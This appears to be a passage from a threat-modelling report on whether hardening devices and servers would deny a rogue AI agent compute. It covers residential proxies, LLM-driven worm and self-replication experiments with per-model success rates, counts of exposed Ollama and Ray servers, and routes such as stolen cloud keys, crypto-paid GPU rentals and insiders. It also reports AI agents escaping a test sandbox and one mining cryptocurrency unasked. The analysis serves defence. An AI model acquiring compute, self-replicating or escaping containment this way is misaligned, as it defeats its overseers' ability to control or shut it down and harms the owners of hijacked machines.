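If criminals infected most exit nodes, hardening could prevent many devices from becoming one. Bitsight has made the most detailed attempt to measure how many are infected. For 55 days from 19 January 2026, Santos and his colleagues bought access to 30 proxy services and recorded the 53 million addresses that the services' traffic came from. They compared these with Bitsight's records of infected machines, which come from sinkholes. A sinkhole is a server that researchers put in place of one that malware tries to contact, so every infected device that contacts it reveals its address. About 15% of the exit addresses had contacted a sinkhole for active malware on the same day they served as proxies. Bitsight also found unwanted or abandoned software, which it calls riskware, at 13% of the addresses, and the two groups overlap.

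Santos calls these figures strict lower bounds, because a sinkhole misses malware that is dormant or still in touch with its real operators. That holds for the number of infected addresses, but it is less clear that it holds for the number of devices that became proxies through malware. The study matched addresses rather than devices, so in a home with an infected TV box and a phone running a bandwidth-sharing app, the phone could be the exit node. Some mobile and home providers also put many customers behind one address. Santos acknowledges that the malware he detected may not have turned the device into a proxy. He also chose the 30 services, out of more than 150, for their weak identity checks, so they may contain more malware than is typical of the market.

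For IPIDEA's brands, the overlap with three related malware families was 15–26%, and Santos judges that the true rate approaches 50%. His main evidence is that Bitsight saw over three million infections a day from that malware, while IPIDEA's exit nodes peaked at 2.8 million. Enough devices were infected to make up half of IPIDEA's pool, but these counts don't establish that they did.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* reports almost the opposite, with malware on "very few" nodes and ordinary-looking software on most. Part of the disagreement must be over what counts as malware. The institute mentions devices that join a proxy network as soon as they are plugged in, but it doesn't seem to count them as infected. Bitsight counts BadBox, which also comes preinstalled, as malware. Neither classification would help an owner looking for an update to install.

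### What an address would do for an agent

A household address mainly helps an agent deal with companies that distrust connections from data centres. When somebody opens an account, logs in or pays by card, the company often checks whether the address's location fits the customer. Lumen found the exposed files of a card fraudster in Vietnam who chose proxy addresses in the same American states as the cards' owners. An agent could do this work for a criminal, and a rogue agent with stolen accounts would have the same reason to use addresses near the accounts' owners. The address alone wouldn't be enough, because many companies also ask for a phone number or an identity document.

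Household addresses are also used for scraping, or collecting web pages automatically. Include Security, a firm quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, says that large anti-bot services slow or block requests from known cloud addresses. An agent on a rented server may therefore be unable to read pages that anyone can open at home. Santos puts the typical price of using household addresses at about $3 per gigabyte, which is enough data for 500 web pages of two megabytes each. SocksEscort charged $200 a month for 5,000 addresses. An agent with even a small income could pay these prices, so it would have little reason to build its own botnet just to get addresses.

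Proxies would also hide where an agent runs from the websites it visits and the organisations it attacks. They would not hide it from the company whose hardware runs the model, which can still see a busy server, a bill and a steady connection to a proxy gateway. The gateway's operator also knows where its customer's traffic comes from, but may not want to tell anyone.

Exit nodes don't run the agent's model, but without them the agent would find it harder to open accounts, and more websites would block it. That could reduce its income and eventually how much computing it could rent, but the effect is indirect and nobody has measured it.

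Lumen reports seeing AI companies collect training data through these proxy networks to get around geographic restrictions and websites' rules, but doesn't name the companies. In iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, Synthient founder Benjamin Brundage said that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand" and that botnets such as IPIDEA had helped push prices down. The AI company Perplexity told iTnews that it doesn't use a particular scraping service with links to a bandwidth-sharing SDK. Demand from AI companies helps pay for the apps and boxes that enrol new homes, but these are companies running scrapers deliberately, not rogue agents.

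There is no documented case of a rogue agent using these networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group, Lumen, Santos and Synthient all describe what people do with them, and none reports a rogue agent among the customers. The closest finding is from Lumen, which discovered files on a NetNut server suggesting that the proxy company's operators used AI models to help build apps and manage their systems. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that rogue agents don't use these networks, because a network built to hide its customers would also hide whether a customer was a person.

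### Which routes hardening could close

| How the device joins | What makes it possible | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in from the internet | A software flaw or weak password | Updates, unique passwords, replacing unsupported devices |
| Infection from inside the home, as with Kimwolf | A device that accepts commands from anything on its network | Safer factory settings, separate home networks, restrictions by proxy companies |
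| Proxy software installed before sale | The manufacturer or a supplier | Replacing the device, or keeping it off the market |
| Proxy code inside an app | The owner's decision to install the app | App-store rules and automatic removal |
| Paid bandwidth sharing | The owner's agreement | A legal ban, or internet providers enforcing their contracts |
| Addresses rented from an internet company | A contract | No household device to secure |

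Only the first two routes depend on a security weakness in the ordinary sense. Nobody has published a reliable split of exit nodes by route, but according to Lumen, the smaller services, with fewer than 40,000 addresses, mostly use infected routers, and their operators look for unsupported models and recent flaws. The large services, with millions of addresses, rely much more on SDKs and on Android devices infected before sale. If Lumen is right, getting every household to update its router would hurt services like SocksEscort but barely affect IPIDEA.

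Small networks have some value despite their size because their customers can often choose a particular device in a particular city, while large services mostly sell cheap traffic in bulk. An agent that wanted to keep one believable address for months might prefer a hijacked router, and hardening routers would help in that case.

Factory infection is harder to classify. Replacing an infected device counts as hardening, and it removes the exit node if the owner knows what is wrong and the replacement is clean. Other precautions are of little use. Changing the password doesn't remove software that came with the box, and an official update might come from the same supplier who put it there. Putting the box on a separate home network protects the family's laptops, but outsiders can still route traffic through the family's internet address.

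The company that controls a platform has far more influence over its apps than the device's owner does. Amazon forbids apps that provide proxy services to third parties, and Roku reportedly bars developers from using proxy SDKs. On certified Android devices, Google disables apps that contain the IPIDEA or NetNut SDKs. Most of the TV boxes in these botnets are uncertified, so Google's protection doesn't cover them.

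In the formula for an agent's losses, a household that joined willingly lowers *s*, the share of a resource that comes from hijacked machines. A box infected at the factory still counts towards *s*, but it lowers *h*, the share that hardening reaches in time, until someone throws it away.

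## Hijacked servers as a source of inference compute

An AI agent can run a capable model on a server with GPUs, but not on a router or TV box. In 2026, two research teams tested whether agents could break into servers and run models on them. The agents completed most of the steps, but the researchers had made the targets vulnerable and supplied the GPUs. Outside the laboratory, thousands of AI servers accept instructions from anyone who finds them, and criminals have been mining cryptocurrency on some of them since about 2023.

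### The Toronto worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they relied on stopped them. Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. They gave it no information about the network and let it run for seven days without help. On average it correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. Only 44% of its break-in attempts succeeded, but when one copy stopped attacking a machine, another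 could try. Reaching half of the network took about five days, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model.

In these runs, the worm copied the agent's software but not the model. The worm is designed to send its queries to hijacked GPU machines, but the team had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so all inference ran on a shared pool outside the target network. Five of the 33 machines represented GPU servers but had no GPU attached. The pool could answer about ten queries at a time for each run, which Guan and colleagues compare to the capacity of a worm that has already captured a few GPU machines. The runs are therefore good evidence that an AI agent with a steady supply of compute can spread through a poorly secured network, but they don't establish that it could obtain that compute itself.

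In a separate test that covered part of the gap, the researchers attached real GPUs to the five machines, gave the agent the administrator's login and had it install the model and start a copy of itself that used the model. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Copying only the agent's software worked in 30 of the 32, so most of the failures came from getting the model to run. No experiment required the agent to break into a GPU machine, install the model there and rely on it for the next attack.

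The 20.4 copies were competing for a shared pool that could handle about ten queries at a time. Each extra office PC or camera gave the worm another position in the network, and perhaps some passwords, but no more inference compute. However many machines a worm of this kind infects, the number of copies that can work at once depends on its GPUs.

### Copying a model from server to server

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do as attackers, tested the step that the Toronto runs left out. Each agent had to find a flaw in a target server's web application, obtain the server's login details, copy a model and its supporting software to the server, and start them. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests.

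| Agent | Model it installed | Took full control | Left a working copy | Working copies, with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 81% | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |

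The paper's main success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, since whoever runs an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. But excluding refusals considerably raises the larger Qwen model's success rate, because that model refused in 77 of 124 runs.

The Claude models installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own parameters, which Anthropic keeps private. The Qwen copy that Opus 4.6 left behind was a much weaker attacker than Opus 4.6. A rogue agent based on a private model could run more helpers this way, but it would have to steal its own parameters before it could copy itself.

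Taking control of these servers was easier than getting a model to run on them. Opus 4.5 took control of the server in every run it didn't refuse, but left a working copy of the model in only 16% of those runs. Opus 4.6, released three months later, reached 81%. Any protection GPU servers now get from the difficulty of installing a model probably won't last long.

In one test, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The model broke into the second machine and left a copy there, that copy did the same to the third, and the next copy did the same to the fourth, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. One successful run is little evidence of how often such a chain would succeed. At 33% per step, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. When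 two of the larger Qwen models had to launch the next attacker themselves, they completed even one step in only 3 of 48 runs.

Such agents could spread even if most of their attempts to replicate failed. If 33% of attempts succeed, a copy that makes four attempts before somebody removes it will leave more than one successor on average. Air and colleagues put each replication at 30–60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which leaves time for hundreds of attempts. Somebody might notice an unfamiliar model occupying an expensive GPU much sooner, but even one day would be enough for the number of copies to grow if there were enough servers to attack.

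The supply of suitable servers therefore matters more than the agent's speed or reliability, and in both studies the researchers provided the servers. Palisade gave its agents the address of a target with a suitable GPU, one easily exploited flaw and login details that the flaw would expose. In the Toronto study, every machine had at least one weakness and could reach all the others. Nearly one in six counted as a GPU server, whereas an ordinary office may not have any. Neither network had active defenders or software to detect intrusions. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, exploitable GPU servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

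### Model servers that anyone can use

Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the company shipped 15–20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory to run their worm's model. Their figures for revenue and price give a slightly lower range, about 12–19 million, and some of that revenue came from networking equipment rather than GPUs. An intruder can use only the small fraction of these GPUs that it can reach and control.

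Some inference compute is easy to reach because of how developers design AI software. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, describes a recurring pattern in which developers assume that their program will run on a trusted network and leave it to the user to provide one. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in login. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but people often open it to the network so that colleagues can use it, and without a firewall that can expose it to the whole internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports that programs meant for local use often expose their internal functions without a login, while those meant for commercial service have tighter controls.

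Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can send it prompts and instruct it to download a different model without breaking in, and the owner pays for the electricity. "Hijacked" describes such a machine only loosely, but an agent gets the same compute as it would from a break-in.

Estimates of the number of open servers depend on how long the researchers watched. *InferD* cites a study that found 320,102 publicly reachable services across 15 AI programs. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days (The Hacker News, January 2026). *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) reports 152,137 addresses from a year of daily internet scans, but only 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026.

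The daily figure, about a tenth of the headline totals, is the relevant one for an agent that wants to run many copies at once. Half of the addresses that Xu and colleagues found responded on five days or fewer. Some of these must have been short experiments, and others must have been the same machine under a new address, as happens with household devices in proxy networks. The exposed population still grew over the year, from 10,473 to 16,059.

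None of these scans counted GPUs, and Ollama also runs on laptops. The installed models are an indirect clue to the hardware. SentinelLABS found models of 8–14 billion parameters on 26% of hosts, more than any other size range, and models of 1–7 billion were almost as common. A small model can run on a large GPU, but people who buy large GPUs usually want to run larger models. SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 hosts that were online 87% of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models each. It calls these hosts highly capable, but it is referring to functions such as operating other software, not to their hardware.

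### Mining on other people's clusters

Some users of Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across a cluster of computers, run larger machines. Ray accepts jobs without a login because its developers intend it for closed networks. They say users must provide the isolation and dispute that the missing login is a flaw. No update had fixed the missing login by the end of 2025.

Researchers at Oligo Security, which sells protection for such systems, reported in March 2024 that intruders had hijacked thousands of Ray servers in a campaign the researchers named ShadowRay. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign by a different group, which they discovered in November 2025 and which may have started in September 2024. This group mined cryptocurrency on the clusters it took over and looked for A100 GPUs in particular. It hid the GPU use from Ray's own monitoring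 and used captured clusters to find others. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

Cryptomining on hijacked GPU clusters is the best precedent for an AI agent running on stolen GPUs, although mining is easier. A miner can use almost any processor, needs no large download, and loses very little when interrupted. Most machines that can mine are therefore useless for running a capable model. But intruders who can keep a miner running on an A100 could run a model on it instead, and the owners of these clusters evidently weren't monitoring them closely enough to stop the intruders.

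Rival gangs also fought over the clusters. They shut down one another's miners, and some blocked competitors from getting back in. Gangs wouldn't bother to evict each other if unused clusters were easy to find, so this is some evidence that suitable machines are scarce. Hardening can constrain an agent only if that is true. An agent looking for GPUs would also have to compete with the gangs already using the clusters.

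Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers are exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They acknowledge that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders. A caption in the same article describes the increase as tenfold, which implies a starting figure of over 20,000 and is hard to reconcile with a few thousand. They give no total for the clusters hijacked in the second campaign, so even an approximate compromise rate for GPU clusters is unknown.

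Closing the intruders' accounts did little to stop them. They distributed their software through GitLab, a code-hosting site, until it removed their account on 5 November. Five days later they were using GitHub, and after GitHub removed them on 17 November, they were back within two hours. An owner who put a cluster behind a firewall would have kept them out of it for much longer.

### How many copies the exposed machines could run

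Any estimate has to rest on guesses because there is no count of GPUs. The table assumes a model of about 30 billion parameters, similar in size to the one that moved across Palisade's four machines. It also assumes that the model is compressed to four bits per parameter, so that one copy fits on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Palisade used GPUs with 80 GB, and a compressed model might be less reliable.

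| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama servers reachable on a given day | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Share with a suitable GPU | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Suitable GPUs per such server | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of those GPUs free for an intruder | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Copies on Ollama servers** | **120** | **800** | **7,200** |
| Real Ray clusters exposed | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
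| Share with suitable GPUs | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Suitable GPUs per such cluster | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Share of those GPUs free for an intruder | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Copies on Ray clusters** | **50** | **4,000** | **180,000** |
| **Total copies** | **170** | **4,800** | **187,200** |

Only the first row comes directly from a measurement. The share of Ollama servers with a suitable GPU is a guess based on the small models that most of them hold. The middle figure for Ray is based on the assumption that the great majority of the 230,000 reported servers are decoys, duplicates or machines within the same cluster. The GPUs that aren't free are those in use by their owners or by rival intruders. The low column combines all the pessimistic guesses and the high column all the optimistic ones, so both extremes are less likely than the range suggests.

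The total leaves out other programs for serving models, as well as GPU servers that have no open AI service but have some other flaw, like the ones in Palisade's tests. It could also be too high, because it assumes that one agent could find and use every suitable machine, which no intruder is known to have come close to doing.

Each copy of the model can serve several agents at once. In the Toronto pool, an A100 handled roughly three queries at a time, and a newer workstation GPU with 96 GB handled six. At three agents per copy, the middle case would support about 14,000 agents at once, although GPUs with only 24 GB would serve fewer. Far fewer copies of larger models would fit. If a quarter of the free Ray GPUs in the middle case had at least 80 GB of memory and were in four-GPU servers, they could run about 250 copies of the compressed 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, one per server.

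The middle estimate of several thousand copies is the most reasonable to use, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many real Ray clusters with GPUs are open to the internet. A scan that separated them from decoys would improve the estimate more than any further count of Ollama addresses.

### Why hardening matters most here

Hardening GPU servers would limit an agent's compute more than hardening any other equipment that Buterin's rule would cover. Securing two servers with eight H100s each protects more computing power than securing a million home routers. It would also make the other machines in a worm like the Toronto one less useful to the agent, because the hijacked cameras and office PCs would have no hijacked GPU server to send their queries to. The agent could still pay for a model elsewhere or rent GPUs with a stolen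 cloud key, but its model would no longer run on hijacked hardware.

Defenders would also have to deal with only tens of thousands of servers, compared with the millions of devices in a proxy network. In most cases the repair is a login or a firewall rule, and nobody has to buy a replacement. The servers' owners have a better reason to act than the owner of a hijacked router. A company whose cluster is mining cryptocurrency for somebody else loses computing time it pays for, and the intruders in the second ShadowRay campaign could also see victims' data and models.

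That incentive hasn't been enough. Xu and colleagues tracked five known flaws in Ollama and found that only 0.43–2.90% of the vulnerable addresses ever moved to a fixed version. Improvement came mainly from old addresses disappearing and new ones appearing with different software, though many of the new ones had the same problems.

Many open Ollama servers are also probably enthusiasts' PCs rather than professionally run machines. SentinelLABS found 56% of the Ollama hosts it studied on telecom networks, which include ordinary home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts differently, the largest cloud companies had 32%, as did telecom and residential networks. It couldn't attribute nearly a fifth of the hosts to any kind of operator. Nobody has the authority over enthusiasts' PCs that a cloud company has over its customers' servers.

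Professionally hosted servers are likely to matter most for compute. SentinelLABS found that hosts at small cloud companies tended to be steadily available, while home and telecom hosts were less often running a model when scanned. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the five networks with the most exposure all belong to cloud or hosting companies. These companies can search their own networks for open servers and warn the customers or disconnect the servers. Several also offer ready-made Ollama installations, and safer default settings in these would protect new servers before anyone found them. Since most exposed addresses disappear within weeks, securing the servers that replace them should work better than asking each owner to update.

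Concentration makes hardening easier but also makes each omission more serious. If hardening removed 90% of the capacity in the middle case, leaving room for 480 copies, one overlooked cluster with a thousand suitable GPUs would triple that number. ShadowRay's largest known victim had over a thousand machines, although Lumelsky and Elbaz describe heavy use of its ordinary processors and don't say how many GPUs it had. A programme that measured success by the number of servers secured could report excellent progress while missing most of the compute.

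The middle estimate is about 0.03% of the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in those four years. Almost all the others are behind some barrier. Securing the open servers would therefore deny a great deal of compute to an agent that can only use unprotected servers or exploit simple flaws, but it would barely limit an agent that could defeat the defences around the other GPUs.

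## Compute that needs no hijacked equipment

An agent that finds no open GPU server can rent one by the hour, buy one, or log in to somebody else's account. The case for hardening depends on these alternatives being harder to use than a hijacked machine. Prices, identity checks, and the agent's access to money or human help determine whether they are.

| Channel | Cost to the agent | Capacity within reach | Identity check | Who can end it |
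|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company, by the hour | The highest rental prices | Large, but with limits on each account | Card or bank details; registration details for a business | The cloud company |
| Marketplace that takes cryptocurrency | Among the lower rental prices | Hundreds of H100s at one provider | Little or none | The marketplace or the machine's owner |
| Reseller or shell company | Rent, plus payments to people | Potentially thousands of GPUs | Company, credit and export checks | The supplier, if it learns who the customer is |
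| Bought hardware | Nearly $500,000 for eight H100s | Whatever people can install and power | Little for gaming cards, more for large orders | Police, or the people hosting it |
| Stolen cloud account or API key | Nothing | The victim's spending limit | The victim already passed it | The victim or the provider |
| An employer's machines | Nothing, or a share of the proceeds | Whatever the employee can use | The employee already passed it | The employer |
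| The developer's own hardware | Nothing | Potentially more than all the others | None | The developer |

Renting servers by the hour and using stolen cloud logins are probably the easiest ways for a rogue agent to get compute, because nobody has to handle any hardware. In both cases the agent runs on a cloud company's machines, which may already be secure against intruders. Patching them wouldn't keep out a paying customer or someone using a stolen password that still works.

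### What eight GPUs cost in late 2026

A typical H100 server has eight GPUs, so running it for a month uses 5,840 GPU-hours. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the price of an H100 at about $2 to $12 an hour, with most single-GPU offers between $2 and $7, and cites a market median of $3.39. The article appeared on the site of Akash, a marketplace that accepts cryptocurrency and competes with the expensive providers in the comparison. Nebius, which specialises in renting out GPUs, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

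| Provider | Price per GPU-hour | Eight H100s for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | $2.73 | $15,900 |
| Market median | $3.39 | $19,800 |
| Nebius | $4.50 | $26,300 |
| Most expensive large cloud company | $12.29 | $71,800 |

Prices rose through most of the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%. If the median also rose 35%, the eight H100s would have cost about $14,700 a month in January.

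In the Toronto worm experiment, each A100 supported three agents. At that rate, eight GPUs could keep 24 agents working at once for about $27 a day each at the median price, which a ransomware gang could easily afford.

A rogue agent could start with much less. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a daily report on the Chinese market, lists one platform's rental price for an RTX 4090 as 1.92 yuan an hour, or roughly $200 a month. This gaming card has enough memory to run the model assumed in the estimate of what exposed servers could run. Matching the middle case in that estimate would take 4,800 cards and cost almost $1 million a month, if that many were available to rent.

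Even $200 is an obstacle for an agent with no money. It could do paid work online, steal, or ask for donations. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, a language model with an online following. At the median price, that would rent eight H100s for two and a half months. But Truth Terminal was a kind of performance art, and its novelty probably attracted the money. Stealing larger sums is harder in another way, because thieves usually need accomplices or companies to launder the money.

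### GPUs that money can't get

An agent could rent less than the price lists suggest. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported earlier in 2026 that customers had booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September. In September, a Chinese customer offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) per server per month for a three-month H100 rental, when the going rate was at most 87,000 yuan, and found no supplier, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*.

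The shortage probably matters more to an agent that wants thousands of GPUs than to one that wants eight. Providers still advertise single GPUs by the hour. Palisade's researchers rented the four machines for their replication chain from three smaller providers and used only one GPU in each. Older GPUs are cheaper and may be easier to find. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a November median of $1.60 an hour for a group that mixes H100s with less powerful chips from 2020–2023, compared with $5.45 for the newest group.

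The GPU shortage supports part of Buterin's argument. When paying customers can't find enough GPUs, an agent that loses a hijacked cluster will have more trouble replacing it. But the shortage also makes the cluster more valuable to steal.

### Identity checks at cloud companies

In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies who is buying its service. Large cloud companies mostly check that a customer can pay. An individual provides a card or bank account, and a business may also have to provide a tax or company registration number. Cloud companies also limit how much each account can rent and look for signs of fraud. To reserve GPUs for several months, a customer usually has to be an established business that can pass credit and export checks.

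Some marketplaces require less from customers. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has built a payment system called x402 that explicitly allows AI agents to buy computing power for their own inference. Hyperbolic, a provider that uses x402, claims to have hundreds of H100 GPUs for rent, a tiny number compared with what the largest cloud companies have. Anyone can create a private cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification, although exchanges usually require it to convert the money into dollars. An agent that earns and spends cryptocurrency may therefore never need a bank account.

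RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known test of whether agents can pass identity checks. It divides self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining resources, copying out a model's parameters and installing them on new hardware. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. Many agents could use a cloud provider's service through its programming interface, but they struggled with identity checks and other security measures.

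One success in ten attempts can be enough when an agent is writing a program, because it can rewrite faulty code nine times without anyone noticing, but nine failed identity checks would give a provider good reason to investigate. RepliBench also never required an agent to complete the whole sequence.

The larger problem with this evidence is its age. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. Air and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 but didn't ask them to rent machines, so the 2025 failures are weak evidence that identity checks would stop a current agent. Developers also have less reason to publish such tests now. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

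The checks are even less effective against an agent directed by a criminal, because the criminal can open the account himself. A rogue agent could pay someone to open one, trick someone into opening one, or use a stolen identity.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation and policy, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as pending in 2026 and said companies would have a year to comply once it was issued. VOVE ID is a vendor with an interest in the subject, so this is weak evidence of the proposal's current status. Even if finalized, the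 rule would not cover an agent that used an American's identity or an American shell company.

The American rules that have taken effect are about China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chip exports to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient runs rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A broader rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

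The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 NVL performs about 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 13,000 units, so it would take about 900 of these GPUs to reach the threshold. An agent renting eight would use less than 1% of that amount, and the rule covers only rentals for companies from the restricted countries.

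The rule might still help indirectly. Exporters must obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before proceeding. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that intermediaries may hide who ultimately uses the computing power. Data centres that build systems to identify the users behind intermediaries could later use those systems to find other suspicious customers, but the rule gives them no reason to check whether a customer is human.

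The European Union has no customer-identification rule for cloud companies like the one the Department of Commerce proposed. Its AI Act regulates companies that develop or deploy AI, among others. Its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to protect their own services, which they can do without knowing much about their customers.

### Resellers, shell companies and bought hardware

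Chinese companies have shown that a customer barred from buying chips can often get the same computing power from someone else. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by export lawyers in the National Law Review, describes how American controls kept the most advanced GPUs out of China, but data centres in neighbouring countries bought them and rented time on them to Chinese customers. The customers seemed to be acting legally, but the Department of Commerce now maintains that the controls have covered this arrangement since 2023.

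Those customers were real companies with staff and money. A rogue agent would need a person to register a shell company, sign contracts and perhaps attend a meeting. Arranging this alone would be difficult, but an established reseller might handle much of it without knowing who its customer was.

GPU suppliers can put some pressure on companies that rent out computing power. Nvidia has said it won't sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. It was responding to a bill on remote access that had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. But Nvidia can't easily see what its customers do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted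 chips to China.

Buying hardware would give an agent more control than renting it. SMM recorded an asking price of 3.4 million yuan, or nearly $500,000, for an eight-GPU H100 server in China in September. At the highest rent it quoted, 85,000 yuan a month, buying the server would take 40 months to pay off, not counting electricity. An agent that expects to be discovered within a year or two would save money by renting.

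A rogue AI that bought a server would need people to collect it, house it and keep it running. They might steal it, or become suspicious of an employer they had never met. But no provider could close the account, so defenders would have to find the building, perhaps from its electricity use, and get somebody to switch the server off. A few gaming PCs in an accomplice's home would be cheaper and much harder to find, and shops have little reason to ask why someone is buying a graphics card.

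### Stolen accounts and API keys

An agent with a stolen cloud login can start GPU machines at the victim's expense and run an open-weight model on them. A stolen API key, a code that lets software use an online service, may only let the agent query a model that someone else runs. Criminals already steal both, and have mined cryptocurrency through stolen cloud accounts. They have also used stolen logins to run up bills for commercial AI models, which security researchers call "LLMjacking".

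Using a stolen account requires no payment or identity document, and the account already has a history with the provider. Universities and national laboratories might be attractive targets because they can have a lot of computing power and weaker security than commercial cloud companies.

Access to a stolen cloud account may not last. The cloud company might notice that a customer who has never used GPUs is suddenly renting dozens, and the customer might notice the bill. Either can cancel the login within minutes of learning about the theft. An agent could avoid attention by renting fewer GPUs, but it would get less compute. It could instead use the account briefly to earn money or find its next victim.

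Hardening can protect keys stored on a vulnerable office server, but not keys that people publish by accident or give away. Unless hardening removes enough stolen keys as well as hijacked machines, the keys will raise *q*, the term in the first section's formula for the share of its loss that the agent can replace.

### Access from inside

An employee with access to GPUs can run an agent on them without breaking in. In September, a Chinese university charged its users 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, 38% less than the market price SMM used for comparison. A researcher there, whose identity the university would already have checked, could give an agent a month on one of these GPUs for about $125 and describe it as an experiment.

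Outsiders can also become employees. North Korean workers have got remote technology jobs at more than 320 American companies, using AI to get hired and to do much of the work. They still needed people in the United States to keep company laptops switched on, so that the workers would appear to be in the country. A rogue agent trying this would probably need similar helpers.

A rogue agent may already have access to computing resources. Companies give AI agents permission to start programs and machines in company cloud accounts, and AI developers run their models on some of the largest clusters in the world. An agent with this access doesn't have to break in, a step that often fails. In experiments by Pan and colleagues (2025), which Air and colleagues cite, Qwen2.5-32B replicated itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine. In Palisade's own tests, the best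 open-weight model, a newer one, managed 33% when it had to break in first. The gap is large enough to matter, though the setups differed too much to attribute all of it to access.

Air and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. The experiments invited this behaviour, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

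### Whose compute the agents used in 2026

In the incidents developers have disclosed, the agents seem to have run on compute the developers supplied. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems, but their model's parameters were private, so the inference almost certainly ran on hardware that OpenAI owned or rented. An Anthropic model, Mythos, escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting real flaws, but Air and colleagues note that its parameters were not copied.

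The third case is about compute itself. Teams affiliated with Alibaba reported that ROME, a research agent they built, had used some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. Firewall warnings alerted them to the activity, which they first treated as an ordinary security problem. The report is genuine, but the public evidence is the developers' own short account, which doesn't establish that the agent wanted money or planned to spend it. The GPUs were part of the agent's own training setup, so it didn't need to hijack anyone else's equipment.

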